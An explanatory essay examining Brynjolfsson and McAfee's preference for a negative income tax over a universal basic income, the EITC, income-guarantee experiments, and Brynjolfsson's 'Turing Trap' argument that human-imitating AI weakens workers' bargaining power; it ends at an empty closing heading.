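# Brynjolfsson and McAfee on basic income, the negative income tax and the Turing Trap

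## What did Brynjolfsson and McAfee propose in 2014, and why not a basic income?

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee study how digital technology changes work, companies and incomes. Brynjolfsson is an economist now at Stanford, and McAfee is a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where both worked when they wrote their best-known joint book, *The Second Machine Age* (2014). In it, they accepted that computers might leave many people unable to earn a decent wage. As a government response, they preferred a negative income tax to a universal basic income. In his 2022 essay "The Turing Trap", Brynjolfsson argued that AI built to imitate people weakens workers' bargaining power.

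A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, regardless of work or income. A negative income tax (NIT) pays people with little or no income and gradually withdraws the payment as they earn more; above a certain income, they pay tax as usual. The United States already has a smaller program similar to the NIT, the earned income tax credit (EITC), which first rises with earnings and later falls. Someone with no earnings gets nothing from the EITC but would receive a fixed sum, called the guarantee, under a UBI or an NIT.

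### Bounty and spread

In the book, Brynjolfsson and McAfee describe two effects of digital technology. "Bounty" is the growth in what an economy can produce, and "spread" is the widening gap between people in income and prospects. Both can happen at once, and they think both are happening. If nine people earn $30,000 each and a tenth earns $100,000, doubling the top income raises the average from $37,000 to $47,000, but the other nine gain nothing.

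The economist Laura Tyson, in Project Syndicate's *Intelligent Machines and Displaced Workers* (2014), accepted this diagnosis and explained how the gap opens. Computers take over routine tasks, so mid-level clerical and factory jobs disappear and many of those workers move into lower-paid work. Meanwhile, a global market raises the pay of the most sought-after people, and owners of intellectual property collect large returns. However, Tyson attributed the slow job growth of the preceding decade to weak demand rather than to machines.

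The philosopher Karl Widerquist, an advocate of basic income, raised another objection in *Review of “The Second Machine Age”* (Widerquist, 2014). He argued that Brynjolfsson and McAfee explain falling wages almost entirely by falling demand for labour, and leave out the power of companies to bend economic rules in their own favour.

For the near term, Brynjolfsson and McAfee recommend better schooling, more support for research (including prizes for inventions), better infrastructure, and taxes on pollution, congestion, land and very high incomes. These policies are meant to speed up growth, which they expect to help job seekers. They doubt this will be enough for the 2020s and beyond, and they discuss the longer term in a separate chapter.

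That chapter opens with "androids", by which they mean machines, with or without bodies, that keep acquiring human skills. They rule out halting the technology, which they consider about as bad an idea as locking all the schools. They also want to keep capitalism, meaning private ownership, voluntary exchange and prices that move with supply and demand. But they expect that selling labour will stop being the way most people get money. Once machines can do a job cheaply, companies will not offer people a wage they would accept. People without wages buy less, so growth slows, companies invest less, and pay and employment fall further.

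### The American history of guaranteed income

Brynjolfsson and McAfee are somewhat sympathetic to a basic income, which would interrupt that spiral by giving people money. The government would pay everyone an equal sum each year, regardless of need. They note that the scheme is fairly simple to run and leaves markets alone. People who cannot sell their labour can still buy things, and anyone who wants more than the minimum can work or invest.

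Brynjolfsson and McAfee trace the idea of a basic income to Thomas Paine, who proposed in 1797 that everyone should receive a lump sum on reaching adulthood, as compensation for the unfairness of inherited land. Later supporters they name include Bertrand Russell, Martin Luther King, and economists of the left and right such as James Tobin, John Kenneth Galbraith, Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek. In 1968 more than 1,200 economists signed a letter to Congress in favour of an income guarantee. President Richard Nixon then spent much of his first term trying to pass a Family Assistance Plan. Welfare caseworkers feared for their jobs, some union leaders feared for the minimum wage, and many working Americans disliked paying people who could work and chose not to. Nixon had dropped the plan by the 1972 campaign. In a footnote, Brynjolfsson and McAfee mention Alaska as an exception, because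 a 1980 law there gives residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil fund.

Nixon's plan was further from a UBI than Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest when they write that it had "many features" of a basic income and that the idea came remarkably close to reality. In his *Special Message to the Congress on Reform of the Nation's Welfare System*, Nixon (1969) used the words "basic income", but he offered it only to families with children. A family of four with no earnings would get $1,600 a year. It could earn $720 before the payment began to shrink, then would lose 50 cents of it for each further dollar, until nothing remained at $4,000. Adults who could work, except mothers of preschool children, would lose their own share if they refused suitable work or training. In the same message, Nixon rejected a guaranteed minimum for everyone, arguing that it would destroy the motive to work. Three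 days earlier, in his televised *Address to the Nation on Domestic Programs*, Nixon (1969) had complained that a guaranteed income "establishes a right without any responsibilities".

The plan that nearly became law was a negative income tax (NIT) for parents, with a work requirement. Friedman also proposed an NIT, and Paine proposed a single payment. Brynjolfsson and McAfee therefore have better historical precedents for the NIT, which they prefer, than for a UBI.

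### Boredom, vice and need

Brynjolfsson and McAfee's answer to whether the coming decades will call for a basic income is "Maybe, but it's not our first choice." They draw their reason from Voltaire, whom they quote as saying that work saves people from boredom, vice and need. In their view, a basic income addresses only need. Work also gives people self-worth, company, structure and dignity, which a basic income does not provide.

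The remark comes from an old Turkish farmer in the last chapter of Voltaire's novel *Candide*. He has no employer; he cultivates twenty acres with his children and sends the fruit to Constantinople for sale. Voltaire did think idleness a misery: a few pages earlier, an old woman, bored on Candide's farm, asks whether having nothing to do is worse than all the floggings and shipboard slavery she and her companions have survived. But the passage recommends occupation in general, and a person living on a basic income could have plenty of it.

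The case for paid work therefore has to rest on the research that Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite. The economist Andrew Oswald found that six months or more without a job harms mental well-being about as much as the death of a spouse, and that little of the harm comes from the lost income. Don Peck, who writes about the recession, repeated the comparison to Marketplace (2011), when the average spell of unemployment in the United States had passed nine months. Gallup's chief executive, Jim Clifton, drew on the company's international polling to claim that people around the world want a good job above all else. The sociologist William Julius Wilson concluded from a career of studying American inner cities that joblessness damages a neighbourhood more than poverty does, and that poor neighbourhoods have less crime and fewer broken families when the people there have jobs.

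Charles Murray compared two groups of white Americans. He used "Belmont" for college-educated people in professional or managerial jobs and "Fishtown" for people with at most a high-school education in blue-collar or clerical jobs. In 1960, 90 percent of Belmont households and 81 percent of Fishtown households had an adult working forty hours a week or more. By 2010 the shares were 87 and 53 percent. Over the same fifty years, the share of Fishtown residents aged thirty to forty-nine who were divorced or separated rose from about 5 percent to a third. Imprisonment in Fishtown more than quadrupled in the three decades after 1974.

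Oswald's result is the most useful of these for Brynjolfsson and McAfee's argument, because it separates the effect of losing a job from the effect of losing income. If lost income explains little of the misery of unemployment, replacing the income will not end that misery. Murray's figures are weaker support because they show work, marriage and law-abidingness declining together, and Murray himself emphasizes causes other than lost work, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee acknowledge.

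This evidence also does not show that a basic income would make people stop working. All of it concerns people without jobs, most of whom had not chosen to be out of work, in a society where nearly everyone else was expected to work. If recipients kept their jobs, Voltaire's other two evils would not arise. Carlota Perez, who studies the history of technological revolutions, noticed this gap. In *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?* (2018), she faulted Brynjolfsson and McAfee for dismissing basic income without looking at experiments that could have shown whether recipients work less or feel more able to work.

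Widerquist doubts that work wards off the three evils, calling the claim "an employers' slogan to justify a subservient workforce". He offers no evidence against Oswald or Wilson, and unemployed people's distress is real even if employers benefit from the belief that people need jobs. But most of the studies compare having a job with lacking one, so they don't show whether wage work does people more good than, say, caring for a parent or farming twenty acres with the family.

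### From the EITC to a negative income tax

Instead of a basic income, Brynjolfsson and McAfee proposed a negative income tax, which Friedman had explained on television in 1968. At the time, a family of four paid no income tax on its first $3,000. Friedman proposed paying families who earned less than that a fraction of the shortfall. If the fraction were one half, a family earning $2,000 would receive $500, for a total of $2,500, and a family earning nothing would receive $1,500. Brynjolfsson and McAfee like that the scheme combines a guaranteed minimum with a reason to work, and that the tax office could run it. However, they mistakenly write that each dollar earned below $3,000 raises total income by $1.50, when in their own example it raises it by 50 cents.

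In practice, they propose making the EITC larger and universal until it becomes a full NIT. They also want it to be easier to claim, since about a fifth of eligible people do not claim it. In 2012 it paid at most just under $6,000 to a family with three or more children and less than $500 to a worker with none. For 2026 the IRS gives a maximum of $8,231 for the larger families, and Kiplinger's *Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) 2026* lists $664 for people without children. To support expansion, they cite work by Raj Chetty and three colleagues, who found that children are more likely to move up the income ladder in states with more generous EITC policies. Those states may also differ in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

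Enlarging the EITC would not by itself produce an NIT. A married couple with three children gets the full 2026 credit only once it has earned $18,290, and loses the last of it at $70,224. An NIT would pay the couple most if it earned nothing. Brynjolfsson and McAfee praise the EITC as a subsidy on labour, and borrow from their MIT colleague Tom Kochan the idea that unemployment, like pollution, harms people outside the bargain between employer and worker. That is a good argument for topping up wages, but less clearly one for a scheme that also pays people who do not work, and Widerquist denies that an NIT subsidises work any more than a UBI does.

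Perez thought Brynjolfsson and McAfee had hardly examined how a negative income tax would run. He worried that employers might cut wages and let the state make up the difference. Gig workers' earnings vary from month to month, so it matters a great deal to them whether they are paid the money monthly or once a year. Perez also asked what would happen to people in places with no jobs. In Friedman's example, they would get the full guarantee. Brynjolfsson and McAfee do not answer the other questions.

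### Paying for it

Brynjolfsson and McAfee never say how large the guarantee should be or what the scheme would cost. Friedman's $3,000 income threshold would have been about $20,000 in 2013 money. At his rate, that implies a guarantee of about $10,000 for a family of four, but they do not adopt that figure.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee instead discuss which taxes to rely on. Income and payroll taxes brought in over 80 percent of federal revenue in 2010, and payroll taxes alone had grown from about a tenth of the total in the early 1950s to about two fifths. Taxing wages and requiring employers to provide health insurance both make people more expensive to hire, which matters more as machines become better substitutes. They would therefore tax and burden labour less, while keeping Social Security and health coverage. To replace the revenue, they suggest taxes on pollution and other harms, taxes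 on consumption, and a value-added tax, which companies pay on the difference between their costs and their prices. The United States was then the only one of the OECD's 34 mostly rich member countries without a value-added tax. They say these options deserve "serious consideration" and admit they don't have all the answers. Widerquist adds that large companies have been effective at blocking any shift from payroll taxes to pollution taxes.

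Brynjolfsson and McAfee mention wider ownership of capital only in a closing list of seven "wild ideas", which they present "not necessarily to endorse them". One is a national mutual fund that would pay every citizen a dividend, much as Alaska does with its oil money. Others are vouchers for food, clothing and housing, government hiring as in the 1930s, and pay for socially useful tasks that citizens choose by vote. Another would use taxes, regulation or contests to steer inventors towards machines that extend human abilities instead of replacing them, an idea that became Brynjolfsson's theme in 2022.

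### Whether people will still be needed

The plan to keep an "economy of workers" rests on a value judgement, supported by some evidence, that work is good for people. It also depends on a forecast that employers will continue to have a use for them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee were fairly confident of this, and expected human data scientists, nurses, managers and busboys to be needed "for some time to come". They pointed out that a person working with a chess program could still beat the best program playing alone, and that Twitter relied on human judges to recognise that a burst of messages about "Big Bird" during the 2012 election concerned politics and not *Sesame Street*. Language models now make this kind of inference easily.

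They also put hope in new companies that find work for people, such as the errand service TaskRabbit, but acknowledged that the scale was small. In April 2013, TaskRabbit was adding a thousand workers a month, while nearly 4.5 million Americans had been out of work for at least 27 weeks.

Some readers thought they were too quick to expect disruption. A Bureau of Labor Statistics reviewer (2015) complained that they had no systematic evidence on which occupations were at risk, and suggested that the advances they describe might not directly affect workers in most jobs for 25 years. If they instead underestimated the disruption and machines do nearly everything, there will be too few jobs for an incentive to lead people to, even if work is as good for them as Voltaire's farmer believed. The guarantee in an NIT would then matter far more than its reward for earning. If jobs stay plentiful but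 Widerquist is right that wage work has no special worth, people who live on a basic income and leave the jobs to others do themselves no harm, and the objection from boredom and vice no longer applies.

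## Does a negative income tax reward work more than a basic income?

Brynjolfsson and McAfee prefer a negative income tax partly because it gives people a reason to work. A basic income also does this, and the incentive is equally strong if the two schemes have the same guarantee and tax rate.

To see why, write G for the guarantee, Y for a person's earnings and t for the take-back rate, which is the share of each extra dollar earned that the person loses through a smaller payment or a higher tax. An NIT pays someone on a low income G − tY. Adding the person's earnings gives a total income of

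G − tY + Y = G + (1 − t)Y.

The payment falls to zero when earnings reach G/t, the break-even income. Above that point people pay tax, and if the rate is still t, the same formula gives their income. Under a UBI, everyone receives G and pays a flat-rate tax of tY, so their income is also G + Y − tY.

With a guarantee of $12,000 and a take-back rate of 50 percent, the break-even income is $24,000:

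| Earnings | UBI | NIT | Final income under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | receives $12,000, pays no tax | receives $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $10,000 | receives $12,000, pays $5,000 | receives $7,000 | $17,000 |
| $24,000 | receives $12,000, pays $12,000 | receives and pays nothing | $24,000 |
| $40,000 | receives $12,000, pays $20,000 | pays $8,000 | $32,000 |

An extra dollar of earnings adds 50 cents to income in every row, under both schemes.

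The book's mistake about Friedman's plan matters here because an NIT that added $1.50 to income for each dollar earned would reward work far more than a basic income could. Friedman's plan adds only 50 cents, as do both schemes in the table.

### Friedman thought they were the same scheme

Widerquist made this objection when the book came out, pointing out that in standard economic theory a scheme's effect on work depends on its guarantee and its take-back rate. A government can set either one high or low under an NIT or a UBI. The book's argument about incentives therefore supports a modest guarantee with a low take-back rate, but gives no reason to prefer an NIT over a UBI.

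Friedman agreed that the two policies are equivalent. In June 2000 the Brazilian politician Eduardo Suplicy asked him how a basic income compared with a negative income tax. Friedman replied that a basic income was "simply another way to introduce a negative income tax".

The NIT is known for rewarding work because people compared it with existing welfare programs rather than with a UBI. When Friedman proposed it in 1962, many American welfare programs cut benefits by a dollar for every dollar a recipient earned, so recipients gained nothing by working. Some people on welfare still lose 80 cents of each extra dollar they earn, according to Linke's *Negative income tax, explained*. Replacing such programs with an NIT would increase the reward for work, but so would replacing them with a UBI with the same marginal tax rate.

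Lowering the take-back rate also costs the government money. At 25 percent, a $12,000 guarantee has a break-even income of $48,000, so many more people receive money and fewer pay for it.

### Where the two schemes can differ

The most obvious difference is the size of the budget. A UBI pays the four people in the table $48,000 and collects $37,000 from them, while the NIT pays out $19,000 and collects $8,000, so both have a net cost of $11,000. *What you really mean when you claim to support UBI*, an online essay, estimates that a UBI would enlarge a $6.1 trillion federal budget by about 40 percent, counting the payments before any offsetting tax or saving. The Niskanen Center's *Reconsidering Milton Friedman and the negative income tax* describes the NIT as arguably the simplest and most cost-effective income floor, but it is more cost-effective than an equivalent UBI only by this gross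 measure.

An NIT is harder to pay out than a UBI because the government has to know what people earn to pay them the right amount. According to IAI's *Why Friedman's free market needs basic income*, families under Friedman's plan would file an estimate of their earnings and receive regular payments, perhaps every two weeks. A family that underestimates its earnings may have to repay some of the money. A UBI is paid in full regardless of earnings, and tax is collected later, which suits the gig workers Perez worried about. In an interview with Linke, Robert Pozen of MIT asked whether the government even has income data for everyone on welfare.

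Voters may also react differently to a payment that everyone sees arrive. Kasy (2018), in *Why a Universal Basic Income Is Better Than Subsidies of Low-Wage Work*, argues that benefits for the poor alone carry a stigma and are easy to cut, while Social Security and Alaska's dividend enjoy broad support. Cutting a UBI would hurt most people if nothing else changed, but if the tax fell as well, many people above the break-even income would gain, just as they would from a smaller NIT. A UBI's political advantage therefore depends on voters judging the payment separately from the tax, which Kasy thinks is plausible.

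A real UBI and a real NIT could use different tax rates. Suppose the NIT in the table keeps its 50 percent take-back rate below $24,000 but taxes earnings above that at only 25 percent. A UBI with a flat tax of 45 percent would cost about the same for these four people. The UBI would then reward low-paid work more, since someone earning $10,000 would keep 55 cents of an extra dollar, compared with 50 cents under the NIT. But the NIT would reward well-paid work more, since someone earning $40,000 would keep 75 cents, compared with 55 cents under the UBI. Brynjolfsson and McAfee do not specify rates, so their proposal could reward work more or less than a UBI would.

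### What would be lost from the EITC

Unlike either scheme in the table, the earned income tax credit adds a fixed percentage to a worker's first earnings. The percentage depends on the number of children. The 2026 amounts below come from the IRS, and the 2027 amounts from ustax.tools' *Earned Income Credit for 2027*.

| Children | Credit per dollar of first earnings | Maximum in 2026 | Maximum in 2027 |
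|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.65 cents | $664 | $685 |
| One | 34 cents | $4,427 | $4,573 |
| Two | 40 cents | $7,316 | $7,552 |
| Three or more | 45 cents | $8,231 | $8,496 |

Leaving aside other taxes and benefits, a single parent of three who takes a job paying $10,000 in 2026 raises their income from zero to $14,500. Under the NIT in the first table, the same job would raise it from $12,000 to $17,000. The parent has more money under the NIT with or without the job, but the job adds $5,000 instead of $14,500.

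The EITC discourages extra work at higher earnings. For the same parent, the credit stops growing at earnings of $18,290, stays level until $23,890, and then shrinks by about 21 cents for each extra dollar earned until it runs out at $62,974.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee's proposal to turn the credit into a full NIT would remove the reward for starting work. The credit subsidises labour, but an NIT payment can only fall as people begin to earn, so it taxes labour from the first dollar. Congress could instead add a guarantee and keep the wage supplement on top, but that would be a different scheme and would cost more.

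Enlarging the EITC, which Brynjolfsson called for again in 2022, fits Brynjolfsson and McAfee's argument about work better. The gain would be greatest for workers without children, whose credit of 7.65 cents per dollar earned only offsets their own share of payroll tax. But a larger EITC would pay nothing to people who cannot find a job.

### Kasy's case against subsidising wages

Kasy, an economist then at Harvard, thinks the reward for starting work is a flaw. He compares the EITC with a UBI that costs the same, with other taxes and benefits unchanged, and argues that the EITC leads people to work more than is worthwhile.

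In Kasy's example, Katy and Jess have jobs and each receive an EITC of $7.50 a week, while Eric has no job and gets nothing. The government changes the payments to $7 for each worker and $1 for Eric. Jess then leaves work, perhaps to look after an elderly relative, and receives $1 instead of $7. The government can use the $6 it saves to raise Jess's and Eric's payments to $4 each while still paying Katy $7, so the total remains $15. Economists usually compare redistribution to a leaky bucket, because high taxes may lead rich people to work less or hide income. Kasy calls this one a "magic bucket", because giving to people without earnings saves money.

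The saving is real only if Jess costs the government money by working. In practice, if Jess stopped working, the government would also lose payroll tax and might pay other benefits, so it would save less than in the example. Kasy discusses another objection, from the economist Emmanuel Saez. If low-paid people work regardless of the tax rules, but some highly paid people quit once they can live on a UBI, the government loses revenue and a wage subsidy may be the better policy. Kasy considers such behaviour very unrealistic. He cites a later model by Laurence Jacquet and two colleagues in which subsidising low earnings is never the best policy if people respond to tax in plausible ways.

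Kasy also argues that part of the EITC ends up with employers. When Congress expanded the credit in the 1990s, more single mothers looked for work, and the competition pushed down wages for low-paid women. By one theoretical estimate he cites, a little over a third of the money goes to employers. A UBI would have the opposite effect, because people could refuse bad jobs if they didn't need a job to live. *A Universal EITC*, which proposes a much wider wage subsidy, replies that the fall in wages appears to be small and that people who work more gain skills that later raise their pay. Kasy accepts that a high enough minimum wage would stop employers from taking a share.

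Brynjolfsson and McAfee's underlying disagreement with Kasy is about how one person's job affects other people. They stress the benefit to the neighbourhood, whereas Kasy points out that when jobs are scarce, someone drawn into the labour market by a subsidy may take a job from someone else. His argument gets stronger as jobs become scarcer. Yet his economic arguments support an NIT as much as a UBI, because both pay people without earnings. They are reasons for Brynjolfsson and McAfee to want a full NIT, though the book gives different ones.

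### How people responded to the money

A guarantee can reduce work in two ways. People with more money have less need to earn, which economists call the income effect. If the payment also shrinks as they earn, each hour of work brings in less, so some people choose more free time instead, which is called the substitution effect. Econlib's *Negative Income Tax* describes an experiment in New Jersey to measure both effects. Researchers assigned families to different combinations of guarantee and rate at which the payment shrank, and compared them with families who received nothing.

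The New Jersey experiment was one of five that tested an NIT in the United States and Canada between 1968 and 1982. According to Linke, recipients generally reduced their work by the equivalent of two to four weeks a year, in some cases because they were studying. The MIT economist Joshua Angrist told Linke that the findings were ambiguous. The researchers had split the families into too many groups to measure the effects precisely, and later checks found that many families had misreported their income. Reporting earnings would have reduced their payments, so families had a reason to hide them, and some of the apparent fall in work may not have happened.

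A more recent trial tested a simpler payment. It grew out of OpenAI chief Sam Altman's belief that AI may make some form of basic income necessary, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. From November 2020 to October 2023, two non-profits gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 people chosen at random from 3,000 participants in Texas and Illinois, and $50 a month to the other 2,000. All were 21 to 40 when they joined, and their household incomes averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised household income by roughly 40 percent.

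Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, reported the results, which they revised in January 2026. Compared with the $50 group:

- The share of recipients with a job was 4.1 percentage points lower, against 63 percent in the $50 group.
- They worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut their hours by about as much.
- They earned about $1,800 less a year, not counting the payments. Across the whole household, income fell by about 28 cents for every dollar received.

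The estimated fall in employment is 2.3 points using surveys alone, 6.6 points using employers' records alone, and 4.1 points using both. The employers' records miss some contract and gig work.

Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, though most who would otherwise have worked still did. They did not find better jobs, and the researchers could rule out an increase in hourly wages of more than 58 cents. Their well-being improved in the first year, but by the end it was no different from that of the $50 group. This gives little support to claims that a basic income helps people find better work or that it leaves them bored and miserable.

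But some people did stop working, and most of the effect Vivalt and colleagues found came from people being out of work, not from shorter hours. Widerquist therefore goes too far in *The Fatal Trap UBI Boosters Keep Falling Into* by claiming that no participant in such experiments responds by leaving the labour force. Widerquist says, more plausibly, that results depend on the design: small grants to people who work little often lead to more work, while large grants to full-time workers often lead to less.

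Even this trial did not test a complete UBI, because recipients kept the full $1,000 however much they earned and nobody's taxes rose to pay for it. It therefore measured only the income effect. A UBI with a 50 percent tax would add the substitution effect, as an NIT does, and would probably reduce work further.

Credits that pay only workers have had the opposite effect on employment. Vivalt and colleagues compare their results with Paycheck Plus, an EITC-style credit for adults without dependent children. In New York it raised employment by 2 to 3 percentage points in its second and third years. In Atlanta the rise was about one point, too small to distinguish from chance, and earnings did not change significantly in either city. The samples and payments differ, but the evidence and the arithmetic both suggest that a wage supplement is better than an NIT at getting more people into jobs.

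### When there are too few jobs

All these experiments measured whether people wanted to work when jobs were available. During the OpenResearch trial in Texas and Illinois, pay for low-income workers was rising rapidly. The results therefore provide little evidence about an economy in which employers no longer need most people, because many would be out of work whether or not they wanted a job.

Recipients also knew the money would stop after three years. In the final year they looked harder for work, and the employment gap narrowed. People with a permanent income might leave work for longer, or train for something else.

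A trial this small cannot change wages, either. A thousand recipients spread over two large regions give employers no reason to offer better pay, whereas millions might. Widerquist stresses this limitation, and Vivalt and colleagues say research on economy-wide effects is still needed.

Mass unemployment would also make the take-back rate irrelevant to more people, since anyone with no earnings (Y = 0) has an income of G whatever the rate. It would make the guarantee harder to fund as well. If a tax on earnings has to fund all of it, under either an NIT or a UBI, t multiplied by average earnings must equal G. A $12,000 guarantee at a 50 percent rate requires average earnings of $24,000 across everyone who receives it. If the average falls to $12,000, the rate has to be 100 percent, and nobody gains anything by working. Either policy would then need money from somewhere other than wages, such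 as the taxes on consumption and pollution that Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest, or taxes on profits.

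## What is the Turing Trap, and what policies follow from it?

When taxes on wages can no longer fund a guaranteed income, a tax on profits could, but the owners of profitable machines would have good reason to resist it. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) doubted that people who had lost their work to those machines would have the power to overcome that resistance. He wrote the essay alone but credits conversations with McAfee and another colleague for its core ideas.

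The Turing Trap is named after the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could answer questions so much like a person that nobody could tell the difference. Brynjolfsson thinks researchers and companies have pursued imitation ever since. He calls AI that matches existing human abilities "human-like AI". He distinguishes automation, in which machines take over tasks people already do, from augmentation, in which technology lets people do things they could not do before, so their work stays necessary. The Turing Trap is a state in which people who have lost their work to machines lack the economic and political power to improve their lot.

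### How workers would lose their power

Brynjolfsson argues that an employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel, because the bulldozer makes each hour of work more valuable and still needs a driver. He believes most technology of the past two centuries augmented people in this way, and notes that the median hourly wage has grown more than tenfold since 1820. A bulldozer that drives itself would also raise output, but most of the gain would go to its owners and designers.

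Most of what a business needs to know used to be in its workers' heads, and nobody could buy it outright or hold more than a fraction of it. Once a company records that knowledge in software, it can own, copy and sell it. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) report in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that companies increasingly train AI models on their employees' expert work, and compare this to asking people to train an apprentice who will replace them.

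Brynjolfsson uses the economics of incomplete contracts to explain why this matters for power. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so employers and workers have to keep bargaining, and whoever controls something the other side cannot do without gets the better deal. Suppose only one technician knows how to keep an old production line running. When it breaks down in a way nobody foresaw, she can ask for more money and for a say in how the factory repairs it. If the factory has a system trained on her past repairs, she can ask for much less, because the indispensable asset now belongs to her employer or to the company that sells the system.

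Brynjolfsson then argues that concentrated wealth tends to bring concentrated political power, which the wealthy can use to keep what they have. Those who lost out are trapped because they can neither bargain at work nor change the rules through politics.

The last step has the least support. Brynjolfsson offers little for it beyond the history of free trade and a remark attributed to the American judge Louis Brandeis, that a country can have democracy or great concentrations of wealth but not both. The step from knowledge to economic power is better developed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, predict that AI will lead to larger companies, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find early evidence largely consistent with this.

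Brynjolfsson acknowledges that none of this is inevitable. If many companies sell similar AI systems, none of them controls an indispensable asset, and competition may pass much of the gain to customers. Cheap AI could also let one person do work that once took a large organisation.

### What this means for cash payments

Brynjolfsson accepts that a fully automated economy could share its output widely. But he warns that people no longer needed for production "would be in a weak bargaining position" if someone tried to cut their share.

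His example is free trade. Economists knew that it would hurt some workers while making countries richer overall, and proposed that the winners compensate the losers. In Brynjolfsson's account, the winners gained power and reneged, and many workers ended up worse off. The comparison supports his doubt about promises of compensation, but not the idea that the losers become powerless. Those workers could not enforce the bargain, but by his own account they helped bring about a populist backlash that led to tariffs.

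The essay never mentions basic income, so applying its argument to a UBI is an inference, though a natural one. A UBI funded by taxing the owners of AI would leave most people dependent on a payment that those owners would like to reduce. The same reasoning applies to the negative income tax (NIT) that Brynjolfsson preferred in 2014, since a legislature could cut the guarantee under either scheme. Kasy argues that benefits for the poor alone are easy to cut, which would count against an NIT while most people have jobs. But if most people lost their earnings, most would receive money from an NIT too, and this difference from a UBI would largely disappear.

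A negative income tax would not restore workers' bargaining power either, even though it rewards earning. In Brynjolfsson's argument, workers have power because employers need them, and a worker whose job exists only because a subsidy makes it cheap has little to bargain with.

A guaranteed income helps workers refuse bad jobs, as Kasy argued, but refusing gives them no power once employers no longer mind being turned down. The guarantee then depends entirely on politics, though recipients could still vote. Retired people do not work either, yet Social Security has survived because they vote and because younger people expect to need it. A majority living on a guarantee might defend it in the same way, unless wealth had already weakened elections, as Brynjolfsson fears.

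The essay therefore gives a reason not to rely on cash payments alone, but not to refuse them. It also gives Brynjolfsson a better argument for work than Voltaire's three evils. In the essay, work matters to people because they can bargain by withholding their labor. Widerquist had complained that the 2014 book left out the power of companies, which is central to the 2022 essay.

### Why so many people favour automation

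Brynjolfsson thinks technologists, businesspeople and policymakers all have reasons to automate more than they should. Copying a human skill appeals to technologists because people have already shown that the task is possible and useful. A professor can more easily ask a graduate student to match human performance than think of something no person or machine has ever done. Researchers also used to call human-level AI "strong AI" and tools that help people "weak AI", which made the second sound unexciting.

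Labour is usually the largest cost managers face. Replacing one worker's task with a machine requires little reorganisation, and the saving is easy to measure. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson add that when workers earn more than they could elsewhere because a profitable product depends on their knowledge, a company can capture some of that pay by making them replaceable. It may do so even if the machine lowers total output, as long as the pay captured for shareholders exceeds the loss to the business.

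Brynjolfsson believes that automation also misses the larger opportunity, which is to create new goods and services. He imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece 3,500 years ago. The Greeks would have had unlimited pots, tunics and cart repairs, and plenty of leisure, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, and about 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

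He gives Amazon as a modern example, because it changed how people find and buy books instead of putting robot cashiers in bookshops. Workers benefited less than the example suggests. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson count more than 1.5 million jobs that Amazon created between 2000 and 2024, but most were low-paid warehouse and delivery jobs, and automation now threatens many of them.

Companies also ignore the harm that lost jobs do to other people. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cited this harm in 2014 as a reason to subsidise work. In "The Turing Trap", Brynjolfsson links declining opportunities to alcoholism, crime and drug deaths.

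### Two companies with a billion dollars of profit

Brynjolfsson's main example for policymakers is tax. Two companies each use AI to make $1 billion of profit, one with 1,000 workers and the other with none. Suppose the workers earn $100,000 each and all the profit is taxable. The corporate tax rate is 21 percent. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates an effective tax rate on labour of 25.5 to 33.5 percent.

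| | 1,000 workers | No workers |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Wages | $100 million | $0 |
| Corporate tax | $210 million | $210 million |
| Tax on wages | $25.5–33.5 million | $0 |
| Total tax | $235.5–243.5 million | $210 million |

The government collects 12 to 16 percent more from the first company and its workers. But that company also generates $100 million more income, so higher total tax alone does not show a bias. A better test compares the tax rate on a worker with the rate on a machine that could do the same job.

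At those labour rates, an employer must spend roughly $134 to $150 for a worker to keep $100. For packaged software, the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) puts the tax on the return from a new corporate investment at 1.8 percent, so the software must earn only about $102 for investors to keep $100. The tax code favours software over workers, but the gap in total cost is smaller than these rates suggest, because the tax on wages applies to nearly everything a worker earns, while the tax on software applies only to the return left after the company has recovered the purchase price.

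The tax advantage for machines shrank after Brynjolfsson wrote the essay, but it has since returned. In 2022 companies could deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they bought it. The share fell to 80 percent in 2023, 60 percent in 2024 and 40 percent in 2025, before that year's tax law permanently restored the full deduction. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the law cut the effective tax rate on corporate equipment from 10.8 to 3.3 percent, and on packaged software from 20.2 to 1.8 percent. It estimates that the average rate on corporate investment is now 7 percent, slightly below the 8.7 percent before the deduction began to shrink. The law kept individual income tax rates the same, so it did little to narrow the gap by lowering taxes on labor.

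How much automation this causes is less certain. In Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's model, the best policy would tax labour at about 18 percent and capital at about 27 percent, and switching to those rates would raise employment by 4 percent. The result depends on how much investment falls when taxes on capital rise. In published comments on the paper, the economists Lawrence Katz and Eric Zwick suspected that investment would fall more than the model assumes.

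Zwick also pointed to studies showing that companies and regions that benefited more from faster deductions bought more equipment, while their employment stayed the same or rose. In one study, companies hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. Tax breaks for machines may therefore change who gets hired more than how many people have jobs. These studies mostly predate recent AI, which can replace skilled workers too. The effect of the 2025 law is also likely to be modest, because the Congressional Research Service expects its deductions to raise business investment by about 1.4 percent.

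### Brynjolfsson's remedies

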